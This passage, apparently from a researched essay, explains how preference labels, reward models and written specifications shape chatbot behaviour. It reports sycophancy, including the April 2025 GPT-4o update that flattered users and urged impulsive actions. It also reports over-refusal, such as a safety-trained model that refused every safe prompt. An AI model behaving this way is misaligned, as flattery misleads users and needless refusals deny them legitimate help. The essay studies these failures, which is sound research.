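| 1 | 32% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 59% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the labels make the chatbot use lists somewhat more often. With a weight of 0.1, the third of annotators' votes that went against lists has almost no effect on its answers, and even a bare majority in favour of jargon nearly triples how often the chatbot uses it.

The calculation assumes that answers with and without lists are otherwise equally good, and that a list earns the same 0.64 bonus on every question. If answers with lists were preferred in the training data partly because they contained correct solutions, the bonus for the formatting itself would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates it, because reward models learn from limited data and developers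 have limited computing power.

The 20% chance of a list must also apply to each question. If the starting model always used lists for a fifth of questions and never for the rest, training could not change the proportion, because it only reweights answers the model might already give. Real models fall between these two cases, and would change most on questions where they only sometimes use a list.

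Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest correction that would prevent the increase. In this example, the correction deducts 0.64 from the reward of every list, which cancels the bonus and keeps lists at 20%. They propose such a deduction for answers that agree with a user's false belief. That would be harder to apply, because a program can easily detect a list but may not reliably distinguish agreement from politeness.

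### When reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

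On the other 60–70% of prompts, the corrections received higher rewards, so training on these rewards would not make a chatbot more sycophantic about everything. The researchers checked this by having a language model write several responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses increased, the chosen one agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement received the higher reward, and less often on the rest.

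This shows that the reward determines the direction of the change, but not that annotators caused the reward to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive that link mathematically, assuming that the reward model has unlimited data and fits the annotators' preferences as well as possible. Their experiment starts with trained reward models and does not examine the labels used to train them.

Annotators may reward agreement more when they judge responses to their own prompts, because they hold the beliefs that the response confirms or corrects. Anthropic's early annotators wrote the prompts themselves, while most of OpenAI's judged responses to customers' prompts. A developer could test this conjecture. If it is right, having one person write the prompt and another judge the responses would reduce sycophancy, even with the same guidelines.

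Some kinds of sycophancy may arise without preference labels. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families. The versions covered each stage from the base model, through training on example answers and preference training, to release. Base models rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. This fits the earlier finding that base models almost never followed a user's hints.

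Those later versions include models that had learned only from example answers, which suggests that the habit can begin before preference training. The people or models that wrote the examples may have taught it, for instance by apologising whenever a user complained. Preference labels could then strengthen a habit they did not create, as in the calculation for lists.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

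On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

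OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

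Thumbs-up labels have almost no annotation scheme. Users have no guidelines, usually see only one answer, and vote when they feel like it. They may give a thumbs-up because the answer was correct, because it was funny, or because it praised their business plan. Without guidelines, none of these votes counts as an annotation error. The voter also wrote the prompt, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect encourages agreement.

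OpenAI blamed the feedback buttons only in part. The update also changed how the model used feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

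The return to the previous version suggests that something in the update caused the problem, but it can't show which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal. The explanation is plausible because user feedback can favour agreeable answers, as the company noted, and because a small change in the balance of rewards can have a large effect. But it is a developer's diagnosis of its own product, like Anthropic's account of its evasive assistant.

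OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

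The user trial was not an independent check on the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so a model that had learned to win votes would do well in them. Berzak's parsers had the same advantage on gold standards based on their own output. Testing whether the model had told users the truth would have measured something other than its ability to win votes.

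OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, to let some users test models early and give feedback, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It planned to change how it collected and used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted for more, but it did not say that it would stop training on users' votes.

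## Written specifications and the AI annotators that apply them

Some developers have tried writing down how a model should behave and having an AI annotator use the document to choose the better response in each pair. The annotator's choices become preference data, and the rest of training can stay the same. This is still an annotation scheme, but the document replaces the guidelines and a language model replaces the human annotators. Bias can enter through the document, the question that the developer builds around it, or the model that answers that question.

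### From a principle to a preference label

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues introduced this method for harmlessness labels and called their list of principles a constitution. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer, criticises its answer according to a principle, and rewrites it. In one example, the model recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and then advises against it. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

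The second stage produces the preference labels:

1. The model from the first stage writes two responses to a harmful prompt.
2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random and turns it into a multiple-choice question about the two responses. One principle asks which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
3. An AI annotator, usually a pretrained language model, reads the question. The researchers take the probabilities it gives to the answers "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1.
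4. They train a reward model on these probabilities, together with human labels for helpfulness.

The data included 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

In one version, the AI annotator reasoned in writing before choosing between two responses. The probabilities it assigned them were then nearly always close to 0 or 1, and models trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, a limit that does not appear in the constitution. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a reward gap of ln 99, or about 4.6 points, and a label of 0.6 to a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The limit therefore reduces the largest gaps to less than a tenth of their size.

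The researchers describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc. Four of the 16 don't mention harm. Under these, the AI annotator chooses the response that is friendliest, most cordial, most ethically aware, or most like what a wise person such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi would say. Since the program picked a principle at random each time, roughly a quarter of the "harmlessness" labels, or about 46,000, are based on one of these four principles.

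Some of the trained models were too harsh, or added stock reassurances to most of their answers to harmful prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues attribute this to too much training on the reward. They also rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses and thought this helped, but did not measure the effect.

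Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. That result can't be credited to the AI labels alone, because the new assistant had also been trained on the rewritten answers from the first stage, while the other started from a plain pretrained model.

### Rules as yes-or-no judgements

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI annotator to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* and propose much more specific rules. They worked at OpenAI, where vague instructions had led to flawed human labels. In one experiment, some annotators who ranked responses about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

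Another gap in the instructions did more damage. The researchers asked annotators to collect varied responses to each prompt, but did not say how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal as a bad example. Only a third of those prompts did, and refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The first model trained on these labels refused every safe prompt in the test set, although the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

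The researchers then replaced one response to each safe prompt with a refusal, marked as a bad answer, and trained again. The second model answered most of the safe prompts, all of which the first had refused. This is unusually good evidence that a fault in an annotation scheme affected a model's behaviour, because the team found which examples were missing from the labels, added them, and saw the behaviour change. The result comes from one pair of training runs, but so large a change is unlikely to be due to chance.

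Mu and colleagues replaced the safety labels with rules made up of small yes-or-no statements, which they call propositions. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A language model acts as the grader and gives the probability that each proposition is true of a response. The reward for a response c to a prompt p is then

R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ_i w_i φ_i(p, c)

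Here R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, φ_i is usually the grader's probability for one proposition, and w_i is the weight on φ_i.

Suppose a user asks for malware. Response A declines with a brief apology, while response B declines and calls the request reprehensible. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the helpfulness model scores B 0.3 points higher than A, the weight for an apology is 0.5, and the weight for judgmental language is −1.

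| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an apology | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Probability of judgmental language | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Points from the rules | 0.47 | −0.93 |

The rules put A about 1.4 points ahead, which outweighs B's lead of 0.3. To choose the weights, the researchers wrote policies that say which combinations of propositions are best for each kind of request. They had a model write four responses of varying quality to each prompt, and adjusted the weights to minimise

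loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least one point higher than the other, as A does here. The only human labels required were the researchers' own judgements of 518 responses, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

The table gives the researchers' ratings of three models. The last column combines the other two into a single score.

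| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained with rules has the best combined score, which gives equal weight to safety and to avoiding needless refusals. A developer who feared one dangerous answer more than several needless refusals might prefer the model trained on human labels. The difference between the models also depends on the prompts. On XSTest, a public set of safe questions that sound dangerous, the model trained on human labels answered 95.5% and the one trained with rules answered 99.5%. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, 99.8% of responses from the model trained on human labels were free of unsafe content, compared with 96.0% from the one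 trained with rules. The raters in the main comparison were members of the research team, but they did not know which model had written each response.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules of this kind suit behaviour that is easy to check, such as whether a refusal contains an apology. Rules for judging the quality of an essay would be much harder to write.

### The constitution and the Model Spec

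Anthropic and OpenAI now publish much longer documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic released its first public constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it because Claude struggled to apply its guidelines to new situations. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the new text plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. The ranking matches the second stage of the 2022 method.

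The new constitution relies more on explained principles than on fixed rules, though it keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic argues that explaining its reasons makes good values more likely to develop, and concedes that Claude's answers may not always live up to the text. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document runs to 84 pages and names Claude as its main audience. This differs from annotation guidelines, which are normally written for the people who judge the answers rather than the model that gives them.

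OpenAI's Model Spec looks more like a rulebook. Its principles have short titles, such as "assume best intentions", "no topic is off limits" and "avoid regulated advice", and it includes worked examples. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model is supposed to write it without raising moral concerns.

The two companies seem to disagree about how to handle unforeseen cases. A reason can cover a case that no rule mentions, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it. Mu and colleagues found that language models were more accurate when asked one narrow question than when given a whole policy and asked for a rating. This is evidence against giving an AI annotator 84 pages and asking which response is better. The finding may not hold for current models, which handle long documents far better than those of 2024. Anthropic could also break its text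 into narrower questions before ranking responses.

### Looking for faults in the Model Spec

If a specification is unclear, models trained to follow it will get inconsistent signals and may behave differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this idea to search for faults in specifications in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair that brought the two values into conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for the board promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Adding versions in which the user leaned towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

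Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used a language model to place the responses on it. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' scores, using the larger of the results for the two values. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 did so across most of the models.

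To relate disagreement to the Model Spec, Zhang and colleagues gave the full document to Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. A response counted as flagged if at least two of the three judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table covers 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Requests | All five responses pass | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
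|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When five quite different answers all violate a specification, the specification may be impossible to satisfy. All five responses from OpenAI's models violated the company's specification on 9.7% of the requests that divided the models most, compared with 0.7% of those that divided them least. But at least one response was acceptable for about 90% of the most divisive requests, so flat contradictions can't explain most of the divergence. The models may have learned the specification imperfectly, or it may allow more than one answer.

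The study's examples resemble the faults of older annotation guidelines. In some, two rules conflict, as the Treebank's two manuals did over "worth". For example, when a request for risky information may have a legitimate research purpose, answering breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks "assume best intentions".

Other cases involve a contested term, such as "objective" in the Model Spec's instruction to take an objective point of view. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges flagged both for lacking objectivity, but it is hard to say what an objective answer would have been.

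The study also reports gaps in the Model Spec. When a user wanted to build a weapon for self-defence from household items, all five models refused, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternative. All the responses were judged to comply with it, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the Model Spec lacks detail. This criticism is weaker than the others, because a document that sets limits on behaviour doesn't also have to rank every answer within them, unless the developer wants to use it as the only source of preference labels.

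In another example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges flagged the refusals because the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits and that models should present views from any part of the spectrum. The researchers see a conflict between these rules and the document's rules on factual accuracy. If the judges are right, the document was clear enough and the models did not follow it. Their shared tendency to refuse would then have come from somewhere else, such as human labels or an earlier stage of training.

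Zhang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, tested only OpenAI's document because it was the only detailed one public at the time. Researchers could now run the same test on Anthropic's new constitution.

### Three readings of one document

The AI judges often disagreed with one another. On 5,000 responses, Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42.

| Judge | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|
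| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% |
| o3 | 35.5% |

If a developer had used these judgements as training labels, the choice of annotator would have changed the verdict on the average response about as much as many edits to the text would have. Given the same document, Claude flagged roughly 630 more responses than o3. Gemini and o3 flagged almost the same number but agreed on only 76.8% of responses, which implies that Gemini accepted nearly a third of the responses o3 flagged.

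Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the specification, not to oversights. In one case, a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. The judge o3 passed it because everything in it was true, while Claude flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories made it unreliable. The specification calls for factual accuracy but apparently doesn't settle whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

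In a second case, a response described in simplified terms how banks decide on loans. Claude accepted it as educational, but o3 objected that it lacked a warning that the model was not a financial professional. None of the three judges was consistently the strictest, so a developer could not correct for their differences by adjusting a threshold.

Before training a model, a team could run several AI annotators over a draft specification and use this kind of disagreement to find the sentences that need an example or a definition. But revising the text until every annotator agrees would favour crude rules, as it does with annotation guidelines.

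### From preference labels back to rules

Researchers have also worked in the other direction, deriving written principles from labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding a short list of principles that would let an AI annotator reproduce an existing set of preference labels. A language model first reads each pair of texts with its label and proposes principles that might explain the choice. A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The AI annotator then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the researchers keep those that agree with the existing labels more often than they disagree.

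They used the method to look for biases in three public datasets. The table gives the share of pairs in which the annotators' choice matched the principle, counting only pairs to which the principle applied. The brackets give the share of all pairs to which it applied.

| Select the response that … | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| provides a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
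| is far too long | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 50.0% (2.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

The AlpacaEval figure for lists is based on only about 80 pairs, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low, but lists won in all three datasets. Vague responses won only about a quarter of the time in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, so the preference for vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models is even harder to attribute to human labels.

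In the boiling eggs example, annotators are told to "choose the response that answers more completely", and over thousands of pairs they pick the answer with the numbered list 73% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to add about one point for any list. That bonus is spread across millions of numerical weights, and nobody has approved it. Inverse Constitutional AI would turn the same pattern into the sentence "Select the response that provides a numbered list format." Few developers would put that rule in their guidelines, and because it is in writing, they can see it and remove it.

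Deleting the rule that favors lists doesn't change the labels. The developer would also have to relabel the pairs using the remaining principles, or correct the affected pairs by hand. The rule may also misstate the annotators' reasons. If the answers with lists were also more accurate, as they might have been, removing the rule and its labels would discard useful information. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with the labels and that several different sets of principles may fit equally well.

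Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract readable features from preference data with sparse autoencoders, a type of neural network that breaks a text's internal representation into separate components. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. For example, if both responses in every pair are the same length, the dataset can't show whether annotators prefer longer responses. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six well-known datasets.

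Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. They relabelled the harmful examples and report a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance. A developer would have had trouble finding those examples from a reward model's scores alone.

Neither method has the annotators check whether the extracted rule is right. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes one that does. In the paper's example, a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes and isn't choosing by alphabetical order, but nothing in a standard reward model favors one explanation over the other. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, a program showed people what it had inferred from each choice, and they could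 confirm, remove or change the inferences.

These corrections improved predictions of the participants' other choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run the experiment on chatbot responses, where a few clear reasons may be harder to find. Their readable dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation between options in moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% between chatbot responses.

### Written rules against learned preferences

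Editing a rule helps only if the AI annotator follows the new version even when its training favours the opposite. Findeis and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels in AlpacaEval, so that the response most people had rejected counted as the better one. Given no principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. Given principles extracted from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than chance.

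GPT-3.5-Turbo had done better on an artificial dataset with three simple reversed rules, such as preferring false answers to true ones. So an annotator that passes a test with simple rules may still apply its own preferences when the responses are realistic. Even GPT-4o got a third of the reversed labels wrong. Some of those errors must come from compressing many judgements into a few principles, and others may come from the model's learned preferences, but the experiment can't separate the two.

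The size of the AI annotator matters too. Given the same written rules, the smallest grader in Mu's study judged 44% of the propositions correctly and the largest 94%, on examples that the researchers had also used to refine the grader's instructions. But an AI annotator may also follow a poor definition too closely, since changing the definition usually moved language models' ratings more than people's in the experiment by Wessel and colleagues.

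### Whether AI annotators should replace people

The best argument for written rules and AI annotators is that developers can correct them. When Mu's team found that a rule wasn't working as intended, they could rewrite the grader's instruction, and the change applied to all the data at once. Correcting human labels can mean discarding them and collecting new ones, often after training has exposed the problem. People who will never see the labels can also criticize the rules if the developer publishes them. Bai and colleagues add that AI labels spare people the unpleasant work of trying to provoke harmful answers.

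An AI annotator is also more consistent than a crowd, but this has drawbacks. People's mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a model that misreads a principle may misread it the same way in 182,831 comparisons. He and colleagues found that asking the same model again gives little protection. An AI judge also hides human disagreement, because it usually picks a winner even when people are divided. Using several models from different companies would add some variety, but they may share preferences, such as a preference for flattery, and the document would not help find a bias that all of them read into it.

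Evaluation can also hide such a bias. Mu's automatic tests used the same propositions as the reward, although the team added human ratings and outside classifiers as a check. A developer who used one AI annotator for both training and testing would have the same problem as in Berzak's study, where parsers scored best against labels based on their own output.

In both *Constitutional AI* and the rule-based rewards, the AI annotator took over the judgements about safety, but human preferences still determined what counted as helpful. Mu and colleagues recommend a similar division for other tasks, with rules for what is easy to check and human labels for the rest. But this leaves people to judge general quality, and the preferences for long answers and lists come mostly from those judgements.
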